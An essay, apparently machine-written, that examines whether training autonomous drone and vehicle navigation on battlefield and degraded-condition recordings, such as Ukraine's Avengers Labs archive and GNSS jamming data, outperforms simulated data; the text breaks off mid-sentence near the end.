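# Training autonomous navigation on failures, degraded conditions and deliberate interference

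## The claim and what a fair test of it requires

Autonomous navigation is the ability of a drone, robot or car to work out where it is and choose its path without a person at the controls. Engineers used to write the rules for this by hand. The machine measured its surroundings, fitted the measurements to a geometric map and planned a route. Many newer systems learn some or all of the task from recordings, so their performance depends heavily on what those recordings contain. Developers can get recordings from simulators, laboratories and uneventful test drives, as well as from crashes, storms and wars.

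Some developers and governments now argue that the second group is worth more. The strongest version of the claim is that a model can learn things from difficult field conditions that no simulator or laboratory reproduces. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) describes a new collection of video from the war by the American data-labelling company Enabled Intelligence. Peter Kant, who runs the company, says in the article that the footage offers "every unpredictable scenario that a simulation can’t replicate". The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* quotes Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, calling his country's archive "unmatched anywhere else in the world".

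Kant has a product to sell, and he gave DefenseScoop no comparison with a model trained in simulation. His company's labels mark aerial objects, types of vehicle and activity on the ground. They help developers build systems that recognise things, but steering requires more than that. The idea still has some merit, because real flights can include faults that no programmer thought to simulate. But a simulator can produce fog or a dead sensor on demand, as often as needed. Only an experiment can settle which advantage matters more, and it is harder to set up than it looks.

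### Basic terms

A navigation model is a learned system that uses sensor readings to estimate where a vehicle is or to choose how it moves. A robot vacuum cleaner that recognises the kitchen doorway in its camera picture may contain one. Researchers call a model that chooses movements a policy. Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, built a policy for a wheeled robot. It takes in the six latest camera images and a picture of the next place on the route, and outputs a short series of waypoints, which a simple controller converts into speeds.

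Nominal data are recordings from times when sensors, vehicle and surroundings behave as the designers expected, such as dashcam video of a dry morning commute. Off-nominal data come from failures, rare events, degraded sensing, improvised equipment or deliberate interference. Mud on the dashcam lens would make the commute video off-nominal, whether the mud was real or computer-generated. Field data are recordings from real operation, whether nominal or off-nominal. People who praise difficult data usually mean difficult data from the field, and it is easy to confuse the benefits of difficulty with those of field recording.

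An important kind of interference for drones targets GNSS, the general name for satellite navigation systems such as GPS and Galileo. Jamming drowns out the satellite signal with a stronger one, while spoofing feeds the receiver false signals so that it computes a wrong position. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a reconnaissance drone, the Ghost Dragon, that can counter jamming by detecting landmarks as it flies over them and spoofing by checking the satellite reading against its onboard sensors.

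Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use, as when someone who took every driving lesson in July first drives alone on January ice. Robustness is how little performance falls when conditions get worse in a specified way. A delivery robot that reaches 95 doors in 100 by day and 93 at dusk is robust to dusk, but this result doesn't show how well it handles snow. A claim that a model is robust can be tested only if it specifies how conditions get worse. Generalisation is performance in places, conditions or vehicles that were absent from training, as when the delivery firm sends its robot to a new town. A robot that copes with dusk at home might still get lost in the new town, even in daylight.

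### Four variables in one claim

A developer who replaces a simulated data set with a wartime archive changes at least four things at once, although Kant's sentence seems to be about reality and simulation.

The first two are source (field or simulated) and content (nominal or off-nominal). A combat archive comes from the field and contains many off-nominal conditions, while a simulated set may contain none because nobody programmed them in. If the model trained on the archive then does better in smoke, the reason might be that its training data included smoke, and simulated smoke might have worked as well.

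Datasets also differ in who steered while they were being collected. Human pilots and drivers steer in most field recordings, and the usual way to learn from these is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded expert actions without letting it act during training. But experts rarely get into the situations that a beginner does. A policy that drifts towards a wall sees a view that no expert recording contains, makes a worse choice, and drifts further. On-policy data cover such situations because they come from the learner's own actions, including its mistakes. DAgger, one method for collecting them, lets the learner act, asks an expert for the right action in the states it reaches, and retrains on the answers. A half-trained policy can crash repeatedly in simulation without damaging anything, whereas Suomela and colleagues consider large-scale on-policy learning impractical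 in the real world. Simulated and real data therefore tend to differ in who steered as well, so an advantage of learning from one's own mistakes can be mistaken for an advantage of simulators.

The fourth variable is the amount of training data, which can reverse a result. Suomela and colleagues measured success rate, the share of test runs in which the vehicle reaches its goal without colliding or getting lost. With 1.2 million samples from each source, the policy trained on real data succeeded in 44% of runs on a real robot and the simulator-trained policy in 22%. With 12 million simulated samples, the simulator-trained policy reached 75%. Which source looks better therefore depends on whether the simulator-trained policy gets the same amount of data or ten times as much. Even the equal-sized comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the real-data policy learned by behaviour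 cloning and the simulator-trained ones by DAgger.

### A two-by-two comparison

To separate source from content, an experimenter needs four training sets, one for each combination:

| | Nominal content | Off-nominal content |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Real flights with clear air, sound cameras and a clean satellite signal | Real flights through smoke and jamming, or with damaged cameras |
| Simulator | Simulated flights over similar routes with everything working | Simulated flights over similar routes with the same kinds of fault |

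The experimenter trains the same model four times, once on each set, and keeps the number of samples, the training method and the kind of steering the same. The experimenter then runs the same test on all four versions.

Suppose the version trained on off-nominal field data makes the fewest errors. The next thing to check is the cell below it. If the simulated faults produced an equally good model, then difficult data helped and their being real added nothing. If the field version is clearly ahead, one more comparison remains, because field data might be better across the board. Write E for the error rate on the difficult part of the test. The strongest form of the claim then requires

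E(simulator, off-nominal) − E(field, off-nominal) > E(simulator, nominal) − E(field, nominal)

The advantage of real recordings has to be larger when they capture difficult conditions. If field data cut the error by ten points in both columns, that would be a good reason to collect field data, but a developer could collect them on quiet days.

Suomela and colleagues point out that extra simulated data are "essentially free", while real-world collection takes a great deal of labour, so comparing equal sample counts ignores simulators' main advantage. The objection is fair for a developer deciding what to buy, who should compare equal budgets and may well reach the opposite answer. Equal counts are still the way to test whether a field sample is worth more than a simulated one. They can mislead, though, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one flight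 hold much less information than a thousand frames from fifty.

The test set has to come from the field, because policies that score similarly in a simulator can perform very differently on a real robot. Suomela and colleagues compared two simulator-trained policies that differed only in training method. In the simulator, the behaviour-cloning version succeeded in 87% of runs and the DAgger version in 91%. On the real robot, they succeeded in 23% and 80%.

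The test should also come from a later period than any of the training data, and from flights and places that none of the four versions has seen. If an experimenter shuffles one archive and splits it at random, frames from the same flight land on both sides, and the model can score well by remembering. In a war there is a further reason. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian defence technology, told Euromaidan Press, in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, that Ukraine's advantage lies in "the constant updating of data", since the landscape and Russian equipment both keep changing. If she is right, a model trained on last spring's jamming has to prove itself on this autumn's. (Fairlamb's remark also suggests that part of the value of such an archive is its freshness, which a buyer loses by waiting.)

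### Why rare conditions vanish in an average

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the experimenter reports a single average. Let p be the share of situations in which some rare condition holds, R_nominal the error rate in ordinary conditions and R_rare the error rate in the rare one. The overall error rate is

R = (1 − p) R_nominal + p R_rare

When p is one in a thousand, a model that fails every time in the rare condition adds only a tenth of a percentage point to R.

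The same arithmetic applies to training. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to lower the average loss, a numerical measure of its errors, over a batch of samples. Suomela and colleagues used batches of 512 for their simulated training. At that size, if one sample in a thousand shows the rare condition, about six batches in ten contain no example of it. If one in a million does, only about one batch in two thousand contains any.

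Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyze how the rarity of safety-critical events affects training. They divide driving into normal events, A, and rare safety-critical events, B. Each sample gives a direction in which to adjust the network (the gradient of the loss or reward), and training follows the average gradient. Liu and Feng assume that the gradients from A average to zero, so only B contributes to the overall average. The gradients from A still vary between samples, though, which adds noise. There are two ways to estimate the overall average: use the gradients from all samples, or set those from A to zero and use only those from B. Both estimates are correct on average. If gradients are also typically the same size in A and B, the variance of the first estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of the second, where ρ is the share of B in the data. If ρ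 is one in a million, the first estimate has at least a million times the variance of the second.

The figure of a million should not be taken too literally, because it rests on two assumptions that are most believable at different times. Liu and Feng defend the assumption that pushes are equal in size chiefly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. But at that point the network has yet to learn ordinary driving, so the pushes from normal events would hardly cancel out, as the other assumption requires. Even so, the rarer the event, the more the ordinary samples outweigh it.

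Liu and Feng discuss training on B alone as one remedy. They add that a collection of crashes would not be enough, because the network also needs near-misses in which the vehicle got away safely. Even within a crash recording, they note, the uneventful minutes beforehand may contain nothing useful. This is a problem for developers who hope to improve a policy by buying crash footage. Training on B alone may also make an actual model worse at ordinary driving as it gets better at the rare kind. Their idealised case leaves this out because it assumes that normal events contribute nothing to learning, so a developer can drop them without harm.

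Machine-learning researchers outside navigation have tried to deal with the problem by changing the score. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses both average accuracy, which weights each group of cases by its size in the training data, and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group with the lowest result. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) trained networks directly for worst-group accuracy, but those that fitted their training data almost perfectly did no better on the worst group in the test than ordinary networks did. The method needed strong regularisation, meaning constraints that keep a network from fitting its training data so closely. Changing the training objective therefore doesn't guarantee better results in the rare condition.

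Worst-group accuracy has its own drawback for vehicles because it does not depend on p. A drone that encounters jamming once a year would get the same score as one that encounters it every morning.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A model errs 2% of the time in nominal conditions and 40% of the time in a rare one. Its developers retrain it with more data from the rare condition, and the error there falls to 10%, while the nominal error creeps up to 2.5%. Whether the retraining was a good idea depends on p:

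| Share of rare conditions in use (p) | Overall error before | Overall error after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.04% | 2.51% |
| 1% | 2.38% | 2.58% |
| 1.6% | about 2.6% | about 2.6% |
| 10% | 5.80% | 3.25% |

In the top row, where p = 0.1%, only 100 of 100,000 decisions fall in the rare condition. The retrained model gets 30 more of those right but makes about 500 more errors on the 99,900 ordinary decisions. The break-even share is the nominal loss divided by the sum of the nominal loss and the rare gain, or 0.5 / (0.5 + 30), about 1.6%.

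This treats every error as equally bad, but some errors often do more damage than others. If a mistake in the rare condition does twenty times as much damage as an ordinary one, the gain in that condition gets twenty times the weight, and the break-even share drops to about 0.08%. The retrained model is then better even in the top row. A developer who expects crashes in the rare condition and only detours in the ordinary one has good reason to accept a worse average.

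So the value of off-nominal data depends on where the vehicle will be used and how serious its errors would be there. For a reconnaissance drone near a front line, p may be far above the break-even point, and the model with the better peacetime average would be the wrong one to fly. But Kant also named item delivery as a likely commercial use of his Ukrainian footage. On the invented figures, a delivery firm's drones would make more errors after the retraining if they met the rare condition in fewer than about one decision in sixty. To justify the retraining, the firm would need some reason to think the errors it prevented were much worse than the ones it added.

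## Ukraine's drone recordings as training data

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence owns the best-known collection of battlefield recordings, a large one that Ukrainian companies already use to build products. The ministry advertises the share of enemy objects that one of its recognition systems finds in drone video. That figure does not show whether retraining helps, because a developer would have to measure the same model's errors before and after retraining. Whether the collection would make a vehicle better at finding its way depends on what the recordings contain and which flights left a recording.

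### From road cameras to drone video

The collection began in 2022, when Russian columns were moving across much of Ukraine. Volunteers gathered footage from stationary cameras beside main roads, annotated it (marked which objects appear where) and trained models to recognise Russian equipment. The fullest account of their work is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, for which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, interviewed dozens of military officials and manufacturers. The volunteers later became the Avengers team inside DELTA, the Ukrainian military's system for collecting reports from drones, satellites, cameras and scouts on a shared digital map. DELTA also began as a volunteer project, which the group Aerorozvidka started in 2016 and handed to the defence ministry in 2023,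 according to a companion CSIS study, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*.

Then Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, and their vehicles stopped driving freely past the cameras. The team switched to drone video, which was harder to work with. A roadside camera always films the same stretch of road from the same height, whereas a drone may show a tank from any side and at any size, down to a few blurred pixels. There was also far more drone video than roadside footage.

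The ministry didn't have enough people to label so much material, so volunteers and private companies helped. To keep their labels consistent, the Avengers team wrote rules on matters such as resolution, season and metadata (details stored alongside a picture, which can include its location). The team can filter the resulting data set into smaller ones, so a drone manufacturer, for example, can ask for footage from a certain flight altitude, camera type or resolution to match its product. CSIS reports that, in operational use, small specialised models have analysed drone footage much more accurately than a single comprehensive one. It gives no figures, but the finding counts against the expectation that a great variety of difficult footage will make a model robust in general. The gain seems to come from matching the training footage to the drone.

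To check the models, the team keeps a validation set that doesn't overlap with the training data. For a model that detects a particular tank, the set deliberately includes difficult cases, such as pictures of that tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes or under an anti-drone net. CSIS says the set allows accurate assessment of false positives, which are detections of something that isn't there. But pictures of hidden tanks mainly reveal misses. To count false positives, the team would also need pictures of decoys and empty fields, which CSIS doesn't mention.

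According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the annotated collection holds 5 million frames, most of them from DELTA. Defence minister Fedorov said in a statement carried by RBC-Ukraine that the frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights, which would average 50 to 500 frames per flight. Frames from one flight closely resemble each other, so the number of flights is probably a better guide to how much a model can learn from the collection.

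### Access in 2026, and a rival offer

Fedorov announced on 12 March 2026 that Ukraine would open its battlefield data to allies for training drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Users train their models on the ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, without direct access to the databases. Among other conditions, a cabinet resolution from the same month excludes applicants that operate in occupied territory or have owners or managers with ties to Russia.

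Britain became the first foreign partner when Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, signed an agreement in Kyiv on 24 August. Its text, the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, creates no legal obligations and provides for pilot projects first. It also lists synthetic (computer-generated) data among the topics for joint research, so the two governments apparently still see a need for simulated recordings alongside real ones.

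The programme for companies followed on 25 September. *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (LB.ua, 2026) reports that up to 12 British firms will be able to train and test models inside the platform without downloading the data. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect its soldiers. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models on the platform, and three products they developed there are in use at the front. The British ministry particularly wants technology that keeps working when communications degrade or satellite navigation is unavailable, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026), so it is at least partly asking for better navigation.

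Enabled Intelligence offers a separate archive commercially, which it advertises as containing 500,000 hours of footage. In June, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) described the footage as training material for drone swarms. UNITED24 Media reports that approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can get it. Kant, who heads Enabled Intelligence, says the footage's uses include logistics, such as taking supplies to places too dangerous for people.

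By the seller's own count, the collection contains 500,000 hours of footage, while 5 million frames would run for only about 46 hours at 30 frames a second. But a buyer can't tell which collection would teach a model more without knowing the number of flights and how much of the footage is labeled.

### What labelled pictures can teach

Annotated frames are used to train models to recognise objects. A person draws a box around a truck and labels it "truck", and the model learns to do the same with new pictures. Outside descriptions of the Ukrainian data mostly concern this task. The Record reports that the data are used to train models to recognise and classify battlefield objects. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that a defence source told the magazine Janes that Britain was considering the data for decision support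 and target identification.

A navigation model needs labels that a box around a truck doesn't supply. A model that estimates position from a camera picture needs the camera's true position at the time of each training frame. One that learns to choose movements by behaviour cloning needs a continuous record of the pilot's control inputs.

Ukraine may hold the missing information. Cory Alpert writes in MIT Technology Review's *戦場映像がAI訓練に、ウクライナ戦争が生んだ「新たな金脈」* (September 2026) that each flight yields thousands of data points, from images to the operator's control inputs, which together show how people and machines responded to changing conditions. If companies could train on the control inputs, their models might learn to steer as well as to recognize objects. However, the ministry's description of Avengers Labs mentions annotated frames and object types, but not control inputs.

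Position is harder to obtain because the location stored with a drone's video often comes from satellite navigation, so it would be missing or wrong on flights with jamming or spoofing. Anonymisation could remove more location data. LB.ua doesn't specify what Ukraine removes, but removing coordinates would help protect its soldiers.

Recognition can still help a vehicle navigate. The Ghost Dragon, for example, looks for landmarks when it loses the satellite signal. A network trained to find vehicles in shaky, blurred video has probably also learned to detect edges and textures that remain visible despite the blur, and a developer could reuse part of it in a navigation model. The ministry says that models trained on its archive already support drones that fly part of a mission without continuous control. Better recognition might improve the outcome of such a mission even if the drone estimated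 its position no more accurately.

DELTA's video service, VEZHA, uses software to rank live streams by how much is happening in them, and it gives low priority to flights over relatively empty fields. This makes sense for analysts with too many screens to watch. CSIS doesn't connect the ranking with labelling, but if the ranking influences which frames people annotate, the archive will have few labelled frames of empty fields, where a drone without a satellite signal has the fewest landmarks to navigate by.

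Skydio, an American drone maker, ran into a similar shortage of landmarks. Its drones estimate their own motion from camera images, and at first this worked only below 30 metres because the ground has too few distinct features when seen from higher up. CSIS reports that Skydio raised the limit to 300 metres with better geometric methods and a large amount of its own data. More data helped navigation here, but it came from Skydio's archive, not the ministry's, and the better geometric methods may account for much of the gain.

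Skydio's teams also visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, after Russian jamming had defeated an older model with fixed radio frequencies. More training data would not have fixed that problem, so the engineers used what they learned from the war to design a drone that resists jamming. A company that credits its product's robustness to battlefield experience may mean this kind of learning, which does not require an archive of labelled video.

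### The ministry's 70% detection rate

The ministry says that a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The 70% figure is a measure of recall, the share of the objects present that the system finds, so calculating it requires knowing how many were present. If analysts count them by watching the same video, they miss the best-hidden objects, which makes the rate too high.

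Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged every object would reach 100%. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate alongside the 70%. It doesn't give a result for the same system trained on other data either, so the figure can't show how much the archive contributed, even to recognition. The ministry says the system works both day and night but doesn't give separate figures for each.

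### Success with and without autonomy

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that these figures were correct.

The comparison is between drones that a person flies throughout and drones that fly the last part themselves, not between training sets. The jump could come from excellent training data, or from sparing a tired pilot the hardest part of the job, which software trained on mediocre data could also do. Some of it may involve no learning at all. One widely used system has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction when the radio link is disrupted, which doesn't require half a million hours of video, and CSIS credits this feature alone with a significant improvement.

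Manufacturers who install an autonomy module may also have to add a computing chip or replace an analogue camera with a digital one, so a sharper picture could explain part of the gain.

The size of the gain depends on which pilots it is measured against. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones have a 10–15% success rate, but that highly skilled operators typically reach 30–50%. A rate of 70–80% is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of the skilled operators and 3.5 to 8 times the 10–20% baseline, although CSIS summarises the gain over that baseline as "three to four times".

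Who got the autonomous drones would therefore matter a great deal. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones, so about one in 200 had such equipment. In its companion study, CSIS describes most uses of AI at the front as experimental. If commanders gave the scarce equipment to their best crews, or saved it for missions that suited it, those crews would have beaten the average even without it. CSIS does not give the number of missions or a breakdown by crew or weather that would rule this out.

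Interviews are a sensible way to study a war in progress, since armies rarely publish their records. But some of the interviewees make or use these systems, and people in a small industry may have heard the figure from one another. Their agreement is good evidence that Ukrainian users consider autonomy a large improvement, but it is weak evidence for the exact percentages and doesn't show where the training data should come from.

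ZIR System, a Ukrainian company that CSIS uses as an example, evidently built a product without the ministry's archive. It sells a module the size of a bar of soap that contains a camera, a small computer and a recognition model trained on publicly available data. The module can also navigate by camera without GPS. CSIS mentions a three-mile flight on a test range that returned to its starting point this way, though a single flight is weak evidence.

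The module may still have been trained on recordings from the war. CSIS names social media as a source of open data for Ukrainian developers, and soldiers on both sides post drone video there. The example therefore compares public data with restricted data and doesn't settle whether real or simulated data is better. The module might also have worked better with the ministry's frames. A developer deciding whether to apply for access would want to ask how much those frames improve results over free footage.

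### Drones that keep changing

Ukrainian manufacturers assemble many of their small drones from interchangeable parts, so the same frame can carry different sensors, a radio relay or another payload. The preferred propeller diameter has grown from 7 inches to 9 or 10 since 2022, because units wanted heavier loads and longer range. In the first nine months of 2024, Ukraine approved 140 drone designs and configurations for use.

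Changing a drone's parts can alter the picture a model receives or the way the drone moves. A wider lens makes everything look smaller and farther away, and a cheap analogue link adds noise, so a model may fail to recognise what it recognised before. A heavier payload makes the drone turn more slowly and drift longer after the same command, so a policy trained on a light drone will start its turns too late. Labelled pictures from many cameras can prepare a model for changes in the picture, but they contain no information about changes in the drone's motion.

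Engineers still do much of this adaptation by hand. ZIR has presets for standard quadcopters of 7 to 10 inches, but every new drone needs manual adjustments, and the whole process takes several weeks to a month. For fixed-wing aircraft, the drone's manufacturer must also work out the weight balance and camera position. This shows how much work can remain after a model has learned to recognise things, though it isn't evidence against the ministry's archive, because ZIR's software learned from public data.

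In principle, this improvisation could be an advantage. A policy trained on flights by hundreds of different drones might learn to infer from the first seconds of flight how its own drone responds, and steer accordingly. The training data would need to include the control inputs and, preferably, what each drone was carrying. The filters that CSIS mentions cover altitude, camera type and resolution, which are useful for training object recognition. Training a policy for heavy loads would require filtering by weight.

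### How the data age

The road-camera models lost much of their use when the front changed and the Russian army left, because the traffic they were built to recognise was gone. This was an ordinary distribution shift, not a deliberate attempt to defeat the models. Training on real footage of the same army's vehicles from the same war did not prevent it, and the team had to start again with drone video.

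Both armies also use decoys and camouflage. In response, Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their recognition models on recent operational data, according to CSIS. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to record enough examples of a new type of drone for training, and then updates the stations remotely.

Russian forces may adapt faster than new training data can be prepared. Executives in Ukraine's defence industry told CSIS for the companion study that Russian forces used to take a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation and may now need only two or three days. That estimate and the one-week figure for a new data set concern different technologies, so they are not directly comparable. But if an opponent can change something important before a new data set is ready, a model will be out of date for part of the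 time it is in use, however large its training archive.

The delayed release also puts foreign users at a disadvantage. LB.ua doesn't give the length of the delay. A few days would hardly matter for most purposes, but several months could leave a British company training on summer foliage for a drone that will fly over snow.

Old footage may stay useful longer for navigation than for recognition, although this is a guess. A drone that navigates by landmarks relies on rivers, roads and hills, which change more slowly than camouflage. Shelling can still destroy a landmark, and snow can hide one. The ministry could measure how quickly footage loses its usefulness by training one version of the same model on each year's footage, with an equal number of flights per year, and testing every version on footage from the latest month.

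### Recordings that never come back

Unlike a simulator, which records every crash, a battlefield archive contains only flights whose video reached someone, and a jammed or destroyed drone may return none. The ministry's statement includes no count of lost recordings, so this is an inference about the Ukrainian data based on how drones work. Jamming that cuts the video link also stops any recording made on the ground, and the memory card is usually lost when a drone comes down in contested territory.

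The effect on the archive can be large. Let p be the share of flights that meet jamming, a the chance that an ordinary flight leaves a usable recording, and b the chance that a jammed flight does. The share of jammed flights in the archive is then

pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

As a hypothetical example, suppose 30% of flights encounter jamming, and 90% of unjammed flights but only 20% of jammed ones leave a recording. Jammed flights would then make up about 9% of the archive, less than a third of their share of all flights.

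A developer who knew a and b could correct the proportions by giving each jammed flight 4.5 times the weight of an ordinary one, but weighting can't supply the kinds of flight that are missing altogether. The jammed flights that leave a recording are probably those with weak or brief jamming, or with a pilot who coped well. A policy trained on them might handle mild jamming competently and fail under severe jamming. In this respect, the limitation Kant attributes to simulation applies to field data instead, because a simulator can produce complete recordings of the kinds of flight that were never recovered in the field.

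Recordings that break off early are still useful because they show what happened just before the link failed. A developer who marks them as incomplete can at least train a model to recognise the signs of trouble. It is unclear whether Avengers Labs keeps them. The ministry says that it continually adds data with practical value in combat, so someone chooses among the recordings that come back. A drone operator and a navigation researcher might disagree about whether to keep one that ends in ten seconds of static.

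### Claims of civilian benefit

Alpert expects the data to outlast the war and become part of the AI systems that civilians use. He thinks they are valuable because war produces situations that AI companies find hard to create for themselves. By his count, more than 100 companies and the British government have gained access since January 2026, when the ministry said that it would offer data from tens of thousands of flights to military contractors and private firms. (His count is much higher than the figure of 30 or so for Avengers Labs and may include other platforms. UNITED24 Media also describes a service called the Brave1 Dataroom.)

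His main concern is regulation. He points out that data collected by American drones over Syria and Yemen also helped develop military machines in the 2010s, but today's trade reaches much further and nobody regulates it. He wants the countries and companies involved to write the rules, rather than leave this to a country fighting for its existence. His argument holds even if the data turn out to be poor training material for civilian vehicles. The number of customers shows that companies expect the data to be useful, but not that training on wartime data improves a model's performance in peacetime.

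The British government makes the bolder claim, suggesting in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* that the partnership could transform public life "from air traffic control to train systems". Its most concrete example is a pilot project that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect a defence site. The government hopes to offer the system later to airports, prisons and railways. It may well be useful there, but it doesn't involve navigation.

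Some civilian drones would face conditions like those at the front. A rescue drone over a burning town has to cope with smoke, dust, damaged landmarks and possibly an unreliable radio link. A parcel drone on a suburban route faces such conditions far less often, perhaps too rarely to reach the break-even share.

### The comparison that Avengers Labs could run

Neither CSIS nor the ministry's statement compares a navigation model trained on the Avengers data with the same model trained without them. The closed platform makes it harder for outsiders to run that comparison, since they can't download the frames and repeat a company's experiment. But it also gives the ministry unusual control over which data are used to train and test a model.

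The British programme would be a good opportunity to test whether training on the recordings helps, because many of the 12 firms will presumably bring models they have already trained elsewhere. The platform's staff could first test each model on recent flights, let the firm train it on older ones, and then repeat the same test. A third version of the model, trained on an equal number of extra frames from quiet flights or a simulator, would serve as the control.

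The recorded test flights would need reliable positions, and where the satellite signal had failed, the staff might have to reconstruct them from maps. The score would be the position error in metres, reported separately for clear and degraded conditions. Policies that steer the drone would also need live test flights, because a recording can't show where the drone would have gone if it had turned a different way. Ukraine could publish the results without releasing any footage.

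## Satellite navigation under jamming: field recordings against laboratory signals

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits IIS in Nuremberg have compared field, laboratory and simulated training data for classifiers that identify the type of interference in satellite jamming. The classifiers don't steer anything, but the comparison is still relevant to the claim about difficult data because every training set contained interference, so no model could perform better merely by being the only one trained on jamming.

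### What a receiver registers

A GNSS receiver computes its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, which makes them easy to jam. The receiver measures the ratio of each signal's strength to the background noise. Jamming lowers this ratio, the position becomes less accurate, and eventually the receiver can't compute one.

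Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, estimate how far the ratio falls. Leaving aside a factor for the receiver's filters, their formula is

q_jammed = 1 / (1/q + Jκ)

where q is the ratio without interference, J is the power of the interference relative to the satellite signal, and κ measures how much their frequencies overlap. If Jκ is nine times as large as 1/q, the ratio drops to a tenth of its normal value. If the two are equal, it only halves, and the receiver may still produce a position, though perhaps a poor one.

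A spoofed receiver still finds satellites and reports a position, but the position is false. Meaconing, a related form of interference, rebroadcasts genuine satellite signals, so the receiver calculates its position from delayed copies.

A model can learn to handle most jamming from the GNSS readings themselves, because they show a weak signal or a missing position. A spoofed reading may show neither sign, in which case the model has to detect a conflict with the other sensors or subtle traces in the raw radio signal. Its training data must therefore include readings that look reliable but are wrong, along with the vehicle's true position.

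Jamming can produce misleading readings too. For *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification*, Heublein, Raichur and colleagues (2025) drove a car carrying a jammer and a smartphone along a German highway. While the jammer was on, the phone kept reporting the same position. At 130 km/h, one of the speeds they tested, a frozen position is wrong by 36 metres after one second.

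### Which models can use a recording of jamming

An interference classifier identifies the type of interference in a short radio recording, so training one requires recordings of jammed signals rather than drone video like that in Ukraine's archive.

A fusion model combines GNSS with other sensors, such as cameras and motion sensors, and has to estimate how reliable each one is. It can also be trained on jamming, but a radio recording alone isn't enough. The training data must include the receiver's output, the other sensors' measurements from the same moment, and the vehicle's true position.

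A model that navigates only by camera and motion sensors never receives the satellite signal, jammed or not. Video from a jammed flight might still improve the model by showing unfamiliar terrain, but video of the same terrain from a flight without jamming would help just as much.

Outdoor radio recordings of jamming are scarce, largely because jamming is illegal without special permission. *The S-ICDF Dataset* (Wielenberg, Heublein and colleagues, 2026) lists eight public interference data sets and describes only one as field recordings. The others mostly come from laboratories, indoor halls and simulators. If data from those sources worked as well as field recordings, developers could avoid much of the legal and practical trouble of jamming outdoors.

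### A highway and an indoor hall

For the 2025 study, the Fraunhofer team mounted a receiver on a bridge over a German highway and recorded 20-millisecond snapshots of the radio signal. Experts sorted these into 11 classes, three for clean signals with different background levels and eight for types of interference. At a second highway, near Braunschweig, the team made 21 test drives with two jammers past a pair of roadside stations. The team recorded these signals outdoors but staged the jamming.

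The laboratory was a 1,320-square-metre hall with a signal generator at one end and an antenna at the other. The generator produced six types of interference. *Evaluating ML Robustness in GNSS Interference Classification, Characterization & Localization* (2024) lists eight arrangements of this hall, seven of them with absorbing walls near the antenna or the generator. The walls changed how the signal and its reflections reached the antenna.

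Heublein and colleagues used 80% of each data set for training and 20% for testing. A neural network trained and tested on highway recordings reached 99.9% accuracy. But only 253 of the 197,827 snapshots from the first highway contain interference, so a program that labelled every snapshot "clean" would also score 99.9%. They consider the F2 score more meaningful for this data set. It combines the share of interference that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. Their best network scored 0.95 out of 1, though the test portion contains only about 50 snapshots with interference.

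When the researchers trained a network on one data set and tested it on another, performance fell sharply. They call training indoors and testing on the highways "ineffective". A network trained on all the data sets together reached about 91%.

One possible reason for the failure is that the proportions were so different. In one of the indoor data sets, only 576 of 41,968 snapshots were clean, so a network that learned from it to report interference whenever in doubt would raise constant false alarms on a highway. A developer could correct this by reweighting the laboratory data, without recording anything outdoors. (About a quarter of the snapshots in the largest indoor set were clean, so the proportions can't explain everything.)

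The choice of antenna also affects the recordings. The researchers placed two kinds of antenna side by side in the hall and recorded the same interference with both. Chirps, signals that sweep rapidly through a range of frequencies, left different patterns in the two sets of recordings. Two real recordings of the same signal in the same room can therefore differ enough to make classification harder.

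### Training in one place and testing in another

Jammertest is an official trial on the Norwegian island of Andøya, where the organisers jam and spoof satellite signals under controlled conditions. They publish a plan of what they transmit, where and when, so researchers can label their recordings accurately. In 2025 the Fraunhofer team recorded around a community house in the village of Bleik and at a parking lot, using a compact single-antenna receiver alongside a four-element antenna array.

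Heublein and colleagues sorted the Jammertest recordings into eight classes: continuous tones, sweeps, noise-like signals, meaconing, spoofing, two kinds of chirp and a triangular sweep. They again split the data 80/20. With the single antenna, the classifier named the right type this often:

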